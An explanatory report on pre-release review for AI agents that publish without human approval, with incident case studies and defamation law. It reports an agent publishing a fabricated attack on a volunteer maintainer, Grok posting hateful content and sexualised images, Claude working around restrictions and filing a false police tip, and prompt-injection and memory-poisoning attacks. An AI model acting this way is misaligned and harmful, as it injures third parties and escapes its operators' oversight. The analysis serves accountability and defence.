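# Pre-release review for AI agents that publish directly to the public

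## How an AI agent comes to publish without a person reading first

A publishing agent is an AI system that can publish text, images, audio or video without a person releasing each item. It usually consists of a language model, written instructions, tools such as a web browser or a connection to a social network, and an ordinary program that links these together and controls when the model runs. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it instructions and can switch it off. Some agents post weather reports or earthquake alerts, while others answer questions on social networks, comment on programmers' code or write blogs.

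Agents of this sort spread quickly in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a private person run an agent with a lasting memory and a set of tools, day and night. Moltbook, a discussion site whose members are AI agents, opened that January. Within three weeks it held over 1.4 million posts and 11.7 million comments, as Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*

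Pre-release review means any check, by a person or a program, that can change, hold or block an item before the public sees it. Whether an agent has such a check depends mostly on how its operator put the system together, so it helps to follow a single item through that system.

### From trigger to audience

When a user of X, formerly Twitter, mentions the agent's account in a post, X creates a record with the post's text, author and time. X's *Event payloads* lists this record under the name "post.mention.create". If the operator has registered a server to receive such records, X sends it there at once, and this triggers the agent. A timer or a news feed can trigger the agent just as well. Nous Research's *Automation Blueprints*, a set of recipes for the company's Hermes agent, lets users trigger the agent with a schedule, an event on the code-hosting site GitHub, or a call from any outside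 service.

The agent's software then assembles the material that the model will read. Dube and colleagues examined one representative Moltbook agent running on OpenClaw. Before anyone else's post was added, the model had about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to read: general instructions, descriptions of the tools, files about the agent's persona and memory, and a record of its dealings with Moltbook. A 200-token post for the agent to reply to made up less than 0.8% of the total. About 500 tokens were instructions, including one to "upvote generously", that the software fetched again from Moltbook's website every 30 minutes to four hours. Whoever controls that web page can therefore change the agent's behaviour between posts, using instructions the operator has not approved, even if the operator approved an earlier version.

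An agent's memory is a less visible source of material. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, built a closed copy of Moltbook, planted false claims in it and let OpenClaw agents browse it. The claims misled the agents' later answers up to 61% of the time. Through routine note-taking, agents saved the claims to long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and the claims influenced later sessions at rates of up to 76%. The experiments measured what agents told their owners, not what they published, but a post can draw on the same memory. A reviewer who sees only the draft would then be unable to tell where a false claim came from.

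An agent on Moltbook writes each post or comment in one run of the model, with no second reading unless somebody adds one. To publish on X, the agent's software sends a single web request containing the text and a user access token, which lets whoever holds it post to the account. X's example requests for developers include fields for a picture, a poll or a paid-partnership label, but none for recording whether a person has read the text. The post is public once X accepts the request. Whoever holds the token can also delete the post later, but people may already have read and copied it.

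A check can sit at any of these points, though it does different work at each.

| Step | A check that can sit there | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A limit on who or what can start a run | The wording of whatever follows |
| Material read | A list of permitted sources; instructions that only the operator can change | Errors the model makes from sound material |
| Draft | A person or program examines the finished item | Whatever the reviewer misses |
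| Posting call | A lock on the publishing credential; a cap on posts per hour | A harmful item within the cap |
| Audience | Deletion, correction, removal by the platform | Harm done before removal |

The approval step, which every item must pass before release, belongs between the draft and the posting call, because that is the only time when the exact words exist but the public has not seen them. Earlier checks narrow what can go wrong and often take little effort, but they cannot catch a false sentence that has not been written yet. The approval step also requires that the agent cannot reach the posting credential by itself. If it can, it can skip approval by sending the request another way.

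Two of X's controls restrict automated replies without checking the text of each reply before it is published. On 23 February 2026, X began to block replies sent through its programming interface unless the author of the original post had mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts. X's documentation applies this limit to self-serve customers. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) attributes the change to a flood of repetitive bot and AI replies, which used to appear seconds after a popular post. The rule stops an agent from replying uninvited, but it doesn't restrict what the agent writes once someone has mentioned or quoted it. X's *Developer Guidelines* also require an operator to get the company's approval before deploying AI-generated replies. That approval covers the application once, in advance, and doesn't include a check of each reply, though it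 is easy to mistake for pre-release review.

### Activity with nobody present

A language model produces nothing until a program sends it text. In a chat, that text is a person's message. For scheduled background activity, an ordinary program keeps a list of jobs and times, and sends the model a prepared message when each job is due. The model works through the message, using its tools, and then stops until the next one. In OpenClaw, the scheduler runs outside the model and stores its jobs in a database, so a restart does not lose them. The United Nations University's *From laptop to organization deploying OpenClaw at scale without forking it* reports that the university adapted OpenClaw for use across an organisation and keeps scheduled workspaces alive so that jobs run while the user is disconnected.

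For much of 2026, OpenClaw's main mechanism of this kind was the "heartbeat". OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a program that woke the agent every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of login), day and night unless the owner set active hours. The program's standard message contained instructions to read a checklist file, follow it, and return a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention, which OpenClaw then discarded. In the January version that Zhang and colleagues studied, the chat window by default hid both the wake-up message and the tools the agent used during the run, so the owner saw nothing if the run ended without an alert.

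The default delivery setting, "none", applied only to the agent's closing message to its owner. An agent with a tool for posting to a website could still post during the run, so an owner who received no message could easily assume, wrongly, that nothing had been published. Moltbook agents worked this way. They started up, fetched their instructions, browsed, commented, and went idle again.

OpenClaw has since retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, ordinary scheduled jobs now do its work. A new installation starts with one called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes and reports to the owner by private message. This makes the agent's activity easier to see and edit, but no one has to review it first. OpenClaw's developers describe isolated scheduled runs as "explicitly unattended: no one is present to clarify or approve", and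 the agent's final reply in such a run has to be the finished product, not a plan or a question.

As a partial exception, when a scheduled agent wants to run a system command that needs approval, OpenClaw pauses the run and sends the owner a request. If the owner answers "Always allow", which can take one tap on a phone, later runs of the job go ahead without asking for as long as the permission stands. Agents can also create scheduled jobs themselves. OpenClaw limits such a job to the tools the agent had when it created the job, but an agent that could post at that moment can presumably schedule more posts.

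Commercial software works this way too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes routines for its coding product that start on a schedule or when a programmer proposes a change, and that leave comments or post a verdict to a team's channel. These messages mostly go to colleagues, but the same kind of routine would publish to the public if it were connected to a public account.

### Scheduled posts, replies and live output

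How much review is possible depends first on how much time there is, and here output falls into three kinds.

The time available to review an agent's post depends on the post's deadline, whether or not a timer started the run. The operator of an agent that publishes a bulletin at noon can have it draft the text at eight, which leaves hours for a person to read it. X's guidelines allow automated accounts to post news, weather and quotations on a schedule. They also allow earthquake and disaster alerts, which look similar on the page but have to go out within minutes to be useful.

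Replies customarily go out within seconds to minutes, which leaves little time for a person to review them. X will accept a reply an hour after the question, so the time pressure comes from users' expectations and the operator's goals. Many institutions answer more slowly. For example, under *Comments and moderation*, the policy of a blog run by DCMS, the British culture ministry, staff check every comment before it appears and aim to answer suitable ones within 72 hours. An operator who rules out human review because replies "must" be instant has made a product decision and can revisit it.

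Live audio and video give a reviewer no finished item to approve, because listeners hear the beginning of a sentence while the agent is still composing the end. The operator can create time for review only by delaying the broadcast. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, a ten-second delay holds about 25 words, perhaps two sentences. The reviewer has to recognise a problem and act within those ten seconds.

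### Developer, operator, platform and the person written about

An item published by an AI agent can involve four parties, who are often strangers to each other: the developer that trained the language model, the operator who chose the model and wrote the instructions, the platform that carries the item, and any person the item is about. The agent software OpenClaw works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as models on the owner's own machine, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*. An operator can therefore change developers without changing anything the public sees. The makers of the agent software are arguably a fifth party, since they have influence through their default settings.

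A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests but does not choose the account, the audience or the schedule. A platform can restrict what triggers a post, attach labels and remove posts. X requires automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label, name their operator in the profile and link to an account that a human manages. The operator is best placed to add an approval step between the draft and the posting call, because it controls the software on both sides of that step.

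The person written about has the least say. X requires operators to honour requests to stop, which helps someone the agent keeps replying to but does little for someone it discusses without mentioning their account, who may not hear of the post until days later. The agent known as MJ Rathbun published a hostile blog post about a volunteer programmer who had no dealings with the agent's operator. One organisation can also fill several roles. A single corporate group develops Grok, runs its account on X and owns the platform, so there is no independent party between the draft and the reader.

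### Review before release and review after it

The alternative to pre-release review is to publish first and remove anything that turns out to be bad. *The Virtues of Moderation* (Grimmelmann, 2015) draws this distinction for online communities, where moderators can prevent bad behaviour beforehand or clean it up afterwards, and can do either by hand or automatically. Newspapers and broadcasters traditionally reviewed material before publishing it. Social platforms lack that gatekeeping, and *Content moderation and the digital transformations of gatekeeping* (Schroeder, 2024) attributes the unsettled state of moderation on them to this lack and to regulation that is still changing.

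Review before publication suited newspapers. They printed a limited number of items, written largely by people they paid, and their deadlines left time for an editor. They were also legally liable for what they printed. Platforms carry more material from strangers than editors could read. According to the Cato Institute (2024), around 27 million new videos were posted to TikTok each day in 2023, and more than 500 hours of video are uploaded to YouTube every minute. Watching the YouTube material once, at normal speed, would take 90,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

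American law reinforced the platforms' choice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* summarises a 1997 case in which a man sued the internet service AOL for being slow to remove defamatory messages and for failing to screen out similar ones. The appeals court held that Section 230, the statute that shields online services from liability for their users' posts, barred the claim. In the passage that the Foundation reproduces, the judges thought it impossible for a service to screen each of its "millions of postings", and expected a service that was liable for all of them to restrict what people could post.

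Three pressures run through that history, and all of them bear on publishing agents: delay, volume and legal exposure.

Requiring a person to approve each post causes delay, partly because reviewers work office hours. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes runs 48 times a day, and 32 of those runs fall outside an eight-hour working day, so anything it drafts in the evening waits until morning. OpenClaw's active-hours setting removes most of this delay, with no drawback unless someone needs the agent to post at night.

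Volume is a real obstacle to review for platforms and for a few very busy agents. Moltbook's comments peaked at 814,983 in a day, and a person would need about 2,260 hours to read them at ten seconds each. But the site's total is a poor guide to how much any one operator would have to read. Dube and colleagues analysed about 3.19 million posts and comments by 47,379 agents over 23 days, and found that 1% of the agents produced 76% of them. Each of those busiest agents averaged roughly 220 items a day, while the others averaged about 16 items each over the whole period. The owner of one of those quieter agents could have read everything before release in a few minutes a week. An operator who says there is too much to read should therefore have to support the claim with a count, and for most of the agents in this sample the count would not have supported it.

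Agents differ from platforms most in their legal exposure. AOL's defence depended on somebody else having written the messages. An operator cannot point to a third party when its own agent composed the words, under instructions the operator wrote and on an account the operator controls. In that respect, the operator is closer to the newspaper than to AOL.

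## What has gone wrong when agents posted unreviewed

Agents have published material that almost no newspaper editor would have approved, from an attack on a named volunteer to millions of sexualised pictures. As far as outsiders can tell, nobody reviewed it before release. The incidents had different causes, and a check that would have stopped one would often not have stopped another. To learn from an incident, an operator needs to know what the agent published, what triggered it, which check was missing, how long the output continued and what ended it.

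### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

On 11 February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library that users download about 130 million times a month. He gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), on The Shamblog. The agent's post accused him of prejudice, blamed his conduct on insecurity and fear of competition, and mixed invented details with material the agent had gathered about him online.

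The dispute began when Shambaugh closed a code change that the agent had proposed. To him the refusal was routine, because Matplotlib's maintainers face a surge of poor machine-written code and accept new code only if a person who understands it is involved. The agent probably responded with an attack because of its instructions. Its operator came forward anonymously some days later, and Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in the later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had set the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule nearly all of its own jobs, and blog often about its work. The blog replaced private reports because the operator preferred reading it to receiving messages. When the agent did report a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

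The agent also worked from a personality file in plain English, which included the lines "Have strong opinions", "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". Its one rule was not to be "an asshole" or leak private matters, and everything else was "fair game". The file ended with an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator does not know when "Don't stand down" was added. Shambaugh thinks the most remarkable thing about the file is how ordinary it looks. It contains no requests for malice and none of the usual tricks for getting a model to misbehave, so an operator who checked it for dangerous instructions could easily have approved it.

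It is uncertain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without anyone directing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator either ordered it or watched and approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI.

Shambaugh gives several pieces of evidence for the first possibility. The code change, the attack and a later apology all came within 59 continuous hours. Posts of around 1,000 words, containing both research and obvious fabrications, appeared faster than a person could have written them by hand. The agent's posts have straight apostrophes and the habits of machine prose, while the operator's statement has curly apostrophes and spelling mistakes. The agent also attacked nobody else, which makes a prankster seem less likely. Against this, the operator is anonymous, took six days to come forward,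 and could have sent the agent instructions at any time during those 59 hours. The only available activity logs cover what the agent did on GitHub, and the operator may have made up the personality file. For the possibility he considers least likely, Shambaugh notes that nothing like this had happened before, and that an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots.

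Much of this evidence is more useful for judging whether software wrote the post than whether the agent was supervised. Speed and punctuation suggest that software wrote it, but they can't show whether somebody asked for it. The split between 75% and 20% therefore rests largely on the operator's word and the agent's later behaviour. One sentence of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the denials on either side of it suggest a missing "not".

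The agent could publish without anyone's approval. The operator says they did not read the post before it went up, and because the blog was also how the agent reported to them, they could not learn of a bad post before the public could. An approval step would have helped in the most likely scenario, in which the operator did not direct the attack. If the operator did direct it, the step would have changed nothing, because the operator would have been the one approving the post. The operator had also rotated the agent among models from several companies, so that no single developer could see everything it was doing.

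The agent ran for six more days and posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. When the agent reported the hostile reaction, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record, and the account then became inactive. By then the post had convinced some readers. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy sided with the agent.

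### Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when X users mention its account in a post. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, used screenshots to document what Grok posted on 8 July 2025. In one reply, it wrote that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in far-left activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", it named Adolf Hitler, and when users pressed it, it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

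xAI blamed Grok's standing instructions, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. By xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought outdated instructions back into use. xAI then ran "ablations", experiments that remove parts of the instructions to see which ones matter, and blamed three passages. One encouraged Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another called for replies that reflected the tone and context of the post, which in a hateful thread meant a hateful reply. The third asked for answers that sounded human and kept the conversation engaging.

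Musk gave another explanation on 9 July, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts more of the blame on users. This can't fully explain the posts, because Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. Czopek points to a different change, which xAI made over the weekend of 4 July. It added to its published instructions that Grok should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims and should assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Both sets of instructions may have contributed. xAI was in the best position to test them, but it also had an interest in blaming leftover code rather than wording it had chosen a few days earlier.

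Either way, somebody changed the text that the model read, and the change took effect in every reply at once. The missing check was a trial before release, in which the new configuration runs on a few hundred recent threads, including ugly ones, and a person reads the results. Each change needs only one such review, however many replies follow.

xAI had good reason to work this way already. In February 2025, Czopek writes, users found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said an employee had pushed the change through, and xAI reversed it when users pointed it out. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised measures so that employees could not modify it without review.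 The July update came less than two months later, through a piece of code that fed instructions to Grok. Perhaps the new review covered only direct edits to the prompt, or perhaps a reviewer saw the update and missed the problem. In the first case, the lesson for other operators is to review everything that can alter what the model reads, whether or not anyone calls it a prompt.

The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. Pacific on 8 July by xAI's times. xAI says it noticed the bad replies that morning, so at least three hours passed before it stopped the update. It then paused the replies, removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system. That evening, after the bad replies had already been published, a post on Grok's account announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which describes a pre-release check.

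### Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026

On 29 December 2025 Musk announced that X users could edit any image on the platform with one click. Users began to ask Grok's account to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results as public replies. Interest took off on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

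The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that researches online hate and disinformation. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) describes how OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini classified each image by whether it was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the people in it looked. The Center's staff then checked by hand the images that seemed to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample, were sexualised, and that 101 of these likely showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts give about 3 million sexualised images, some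 23,000 of them likely showing children.

With a sample of this size, the sampling error on the 65% figure is less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children rests on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The classifier also makes errors. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms, was 95%. Checking by hand removes false alarms from the count of children, but it can't recover pictures the classifier missed.

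The Center's definition of a sexualised image matters more than either kind of error. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the definition, which includes sexual positions and sexual fluids but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or "similarly revealing clothing". An ordinary beach picture could qualify. The Center also did not examine the requests or the original photographs. The Independent reported, in an article that Newswav reposted, that the Center could not tell edited photographs from pictures Grok had made from scratch, or know whether the people shown had consented. The three million figure is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of people wronged remains unknown.

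Two other teams studied the same episode and found lower shares. Conger and colleagues had two AI models examine 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that 41% of posts contained sexualised images of women, and did not count men or children. The European organisation AI Forensics reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 53% of 20,000 images collected between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. The gap between 41% and 65% probably reflects what each team counted more than any disagreement about the facts. Even the lowest estimate comes to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

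AI Forensics also has the best evidence on what prompted the images. Simple, direct requests were enough, and users did not have to get around any protection. In its sample, 95% of the mentions of Grok were replies to somebody else's post, which suggests that many requests concerned another person's photograph. AI Forensics calls this "foreseeable misuse", and its timeline supports the term, because the problem was visible before the one-click feature multiplied it. Requests to undress people had grown throughout December, and on 28 December Grok's account posted an acknowledgement that it had generated sexualised images of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Musk announced the feature the next day.

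The missing check was a program that examined each request or finished image and refused some of them. The Center sorted its sample with a small commercial model, and xAI could have run something similar on each image before posting it. People could also have reviewed the images. Grok produced about 17,400 an hour on average, so at ten seconds an image, some 48 people working at any given moment could have looked at every one, though peaks would have needed more. The work would have been expensive and miserable, but a large company could have paid for it or slowed the feature until it had something better. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

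The public feature ran with few limits for about 11 days. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, X restricted image generation to paying users. Verified users' share of the images in AI Forensics' data then rose from 22% to virtually all of them. Fewer images were made, but paying users could still make them. On 14 January X announced that nobody could prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing any longer. AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January the share of images with people in minimal attire had dropped below 10%, so the company could put a working restriction in place within days once it decided to. But Conger and colleagues saw Grok still producing images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

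Removing what Grok had already posted also went badly. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X. Engadget reports that even when X had deleted a post, the image remained available to anyone with its direct address.

### Where the investigations of Grok stand

Governments reacted quickly to the images at first. France opened an investigation on 2 January 2026, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January. The British and European Union inquiries, which bear most directly on pre-release review, are still open.

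Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the investigation as open. Ofcom has narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. It set aside the duties to protect children from harmful but legal material, without making a finding on them. It had found that accounts that had not proved their age could view some age-restricted pornography. X fixed that fault, which Ofcom says had no direct connection with the Grok reports. Ofcom has not yet issued a provisional notice, which would formally set out its case against X and invite a reply.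 If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The EU's inquiry falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 26 January 2026), the inquiry concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report on those functions before deploying them. Requiring such a report is a kind of pre-release review, but it applies to a whole feature and would not catch a single bad picture.

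Vergnolle, a legal scholar whose study of the case is forthcoming, still treated the Commission's investigation as pending on 3 December. She found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". AI Forensics is slightly less critical of the reports, since X names generative AI in general as a significant source of risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a system related to it. She is arguing for firm enforcement, and she overstates the evidence when she writes that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were generated. The Center's figure is an estimate of sexualised images of children, using a definition that includes swimwear, and no court or regulator has classified the images. Her point about the missing assessment doesn't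 depend on that number.

Nearly a year after the images appeared, neither regulator has ruled on which checks X should have had. Until one does, other operators will have to decide for themselves which checks they need.

### Grok's false accusations, August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Grok's account posted a call for Musk's assassination and a baseless claim that he watched child sexual abuse material. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026) describes both messages as widely shared. Users had manipulated the chatbot into repeating words they had written.

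The posts were afterwards blamed on a "prompt-injection glitch", a phrase in the headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In a prompt injection, a model treats text it was meant to work on as an instruction. The term fits the facts, but its source is weak. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), which summarises reporting by the technology site Futurism, says the phrase came from the chatbot itself when somebody asked it about its posts. The chatbot also said there was no evidence for the accusation. A language model explains its own failure the same way it writes any other reply, from the text in front of it, and nothing suggests that Grok had consulted xAI's records. In July 2025, by contrast, xAI itself gave the hour of the update and the lines at fault.

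The missing check is easier to identify than the technical fault. A program that examined only the finished reply could have held both the accusation of a grave crime against a named, living person and the call to kill him, without knowing how users had produced them. Unlike an input filter, such a check does not have to anticipate each new trick. If the account could publish this about the company's owner, a private person presumably had no better protection. It is unclear how long the replies continued or what ended them.

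Microsoft had the same problem ten years earlier with Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in March 2016. Users soon provoked Tay into posting racist messages and praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Musk had also blamed manipulation for Grok's replies of July 2025. Better defences against manipulation would have helped in August 2026, when users turned the account against its operator's purposes. They would have done nothing about the flood of images, because the people who asked for undressed photographs were using the image feature in the ordinary way, and it did what they asked.

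### Publication that nobody intended

MJ Rathbun had a blog and Grok has an account, so their operators at least knew where the output would appear. Agents with a web browser can also publish in places their operators never thought of as outlets. In incidents disclosed in September 2026, OpenAI's agents put images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users on hosting sites and used wikis as message boards. An image host is a convenient place for an agent to keep a file during a task, and a wiki lets one agent leave text for another, but strangers can generally see what is posted on either.

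Anthropic disclosed a similar set of incidents on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

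The tip went to the police rather than the public and was marked as spam, so it did little harm that anyone has identified. It was still a false statement to an outside body about a serious crime. The agent sent it through an ordinary web form, so an approval step on Anthropic's social media accounts would not have caught it. The missing check was a limit on where the agent could send anything, such as a list of permitted sites with all other forms and uploads blocked.

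Detection was also slow. Anthropic took two months to find and report the tip, a delay the Philadelphia police called unacceptable, Fortune reported that October. Nobody was watching for the tip, whereas users saw Grok's antisemitic replies within hours because the replies appeared on a busy public account and people complained. Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

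### How often agents publish something bad

News reports are a poor guide to how often agents post harmful content when nobody reviews it first. Moltbook offers a rough measure, since most of the agents there post without any approval step. A study of 228,684 Moltbook posts classed 18.28% of them as toxic, manipulative or malicious.

That share doesn't carry over directly to other agents. The three categories range from rudeness to fraud, so the harm varies. The Tsinghua estimate suggests that people posing as bots or closely steering their agents may have written much of the material. A few agents also write most of what appears on the site, and if those were the worst behaved too, a typical owner's agent may have published nothing objectionable. Far fewer than 18% of the posts from an agent that reports rainfall would presumably be objectionable, but that might not be true of an agent that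 argues with strangers. An operator can estimate the share for their own agent by having it draft a few hundred items without publishing them and counting the bad ones.

Several of the incidents had more than one cause. Grok's July 2025 instructions caused harm partly because users supplied hateful threads, and MJ Rathbun's file may have changed without its operator's knowledge. The table lists each case under the cause that its operator could most easily have removed.

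| Cause | Case | Missing check | How long it ran | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | A person reading each post before release; a personality file that only the operator can change | Six more days after the attack | The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown |
| Configuration change | Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025 | A trial of every change to what the model reads | 16 hours | xAI paused replies |
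| Hostile input | Grok's false accusations, August 2026; Tay, March 2016 | A check on the finished reply | Grok: unclear; Tay: under a day | Grok: unclear; Microsoft took Tay offline |
| Undeclared channel | OpenAI's agents on image hosts and wikis; Claude's false police tip, July 2026 | A list of permitted sites, with other forms and uploads blocked | Claude's tip: two months until detected and reported | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |
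| Foreseeable misuse | Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 to January 2026 | A program that refuses certain requests or holds certain images | About 11 days before the first restriction, 16 before the second | X limited the feature to paying users, then barred revealing images of real people |

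## Who is legally responsible for what an agent publishes

Several of the posts described above made false claims about identifiable people. MJ Rathbun's blog post contained invented details about Scott Shambaugh, and Grok's account accused Elon Musk of a grave crime. Defamation is probably the claim an operator is most likely to face over an agent's words. It is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or organisation, communicated to others, that harms their reputation. No court in the cases below accepted the argument that nobody is responsible because a machine wrote the text. The courts differ more over what the person written about has to prove, which determines how much a warning label or pre-release review protects the operator.

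Nobody can sue the agent itself, so a claimant has to find a person or company behind it. A new law could change that. Claims Journal reports that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 for a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to autonomous firms.

### What a claimant has to show

A defamation claim usually turns on publication, identification, falsity, harm and fault. Each raises some new difficulty when a language model composed the statement.

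Publication means that somebody other than the subject received the statement. This is rarely in doubt for a post on a public account, but it can be hard to show for a chatbot's private answers. When the American activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false answers about him, Google objected that he had not said who received them. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) let the claim continue, partly because a Google chatbot had stated that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about Starbuck. That figure is no better evidence than Grok's explanation of its own posts, and Adams accepted it only because, at this early stage, Delaware requires a claim to be possible, not probable.

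Identification means that readers can tell whom the statement is about. Automated systems can mistakenly attach one party's record to another. In a Munich case described below, Google's software presented complaints about other companies as complaints about an unrelated publisher. An operator can therefore defame someone it has never heard of, and a list of sensitive names would not catch the error.

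Falsity seems to be the easy element to prove when the model has made something up. Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of rape and a criminal conviction, and Google does not contend that any of them is true. It is harder for an operator to defend a statement that might be true. A newspaper can produce a reporter's notes, but an operator has nothing comparable unless it kept the material the model read before writing the post.

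The harm must be to the claimant's reputation, though the rules for proving it vary even within the United States. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not let courts presume damage, but Adams found that emotional distress was enough for Starbuck's claim to proceed. Chatbot answers vary from user to user, so it is difficult to establish how many people saw which accusation. Harm from a post is easier to prove because the wording is fixed and there is usually a view count.

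Fault concerns what the defendant knew or should have done. A model has no state of mind that a court could examine, so the court considers the people involved with it instead. Legal systems differ more on fault than on any other element.

### Fault in the United States, England and Germany

| | Fault the claimant must show | Who has to prove truth or falsity | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually negligence for a private person; "actual malice" for a public figure | Usually the claimant | Varies by state |
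| England and Wales | None, though some defences depend on what the defendant believed | The defendant | Serious harm to reputation |
| Germany, for an order to stop | None | The defendant, if the claim damages reputation | An infringement of personality rights |

Negligence means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It does not require ill will, but the claimant must prove it with clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is an organisation, Adams explains, the claimant must eventually show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. When an agent publishes without review, nobody at the operator has considered the statement before it goes out. The evidence must then come from something earlier, such as the agent's instructions,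 its history of errors, or complaints that the operator ignored.

In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show that publication caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. A business must show serious financial loss. Inforrm, a British media-law blog, points out that a claimant might fail this test over a chatbot's answer to one person who did not believe it. An operator cannot make that argument about a widely read post. Two defences also require somebody to have held a belief. Honest opinion fails if the defendant did not hold the opinion, and the public-interest defence requires a reasonable belief that publishing the particular statement was in the public interest. An operator who never read the post will struggle to show either. Reading drafts can therefore help an operator's defence in England even if the reviewer gets a fact wrong.

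German courts treat reputation as part of the right of personality, which companies and associations have as well as people. A court can order a defendant to stop making a statement without finding fault, but damages generally require intention or negligence. The German rulings below all concern orders to stop, so they offer little guidance on how much money an operator might owe.

### The German rulings

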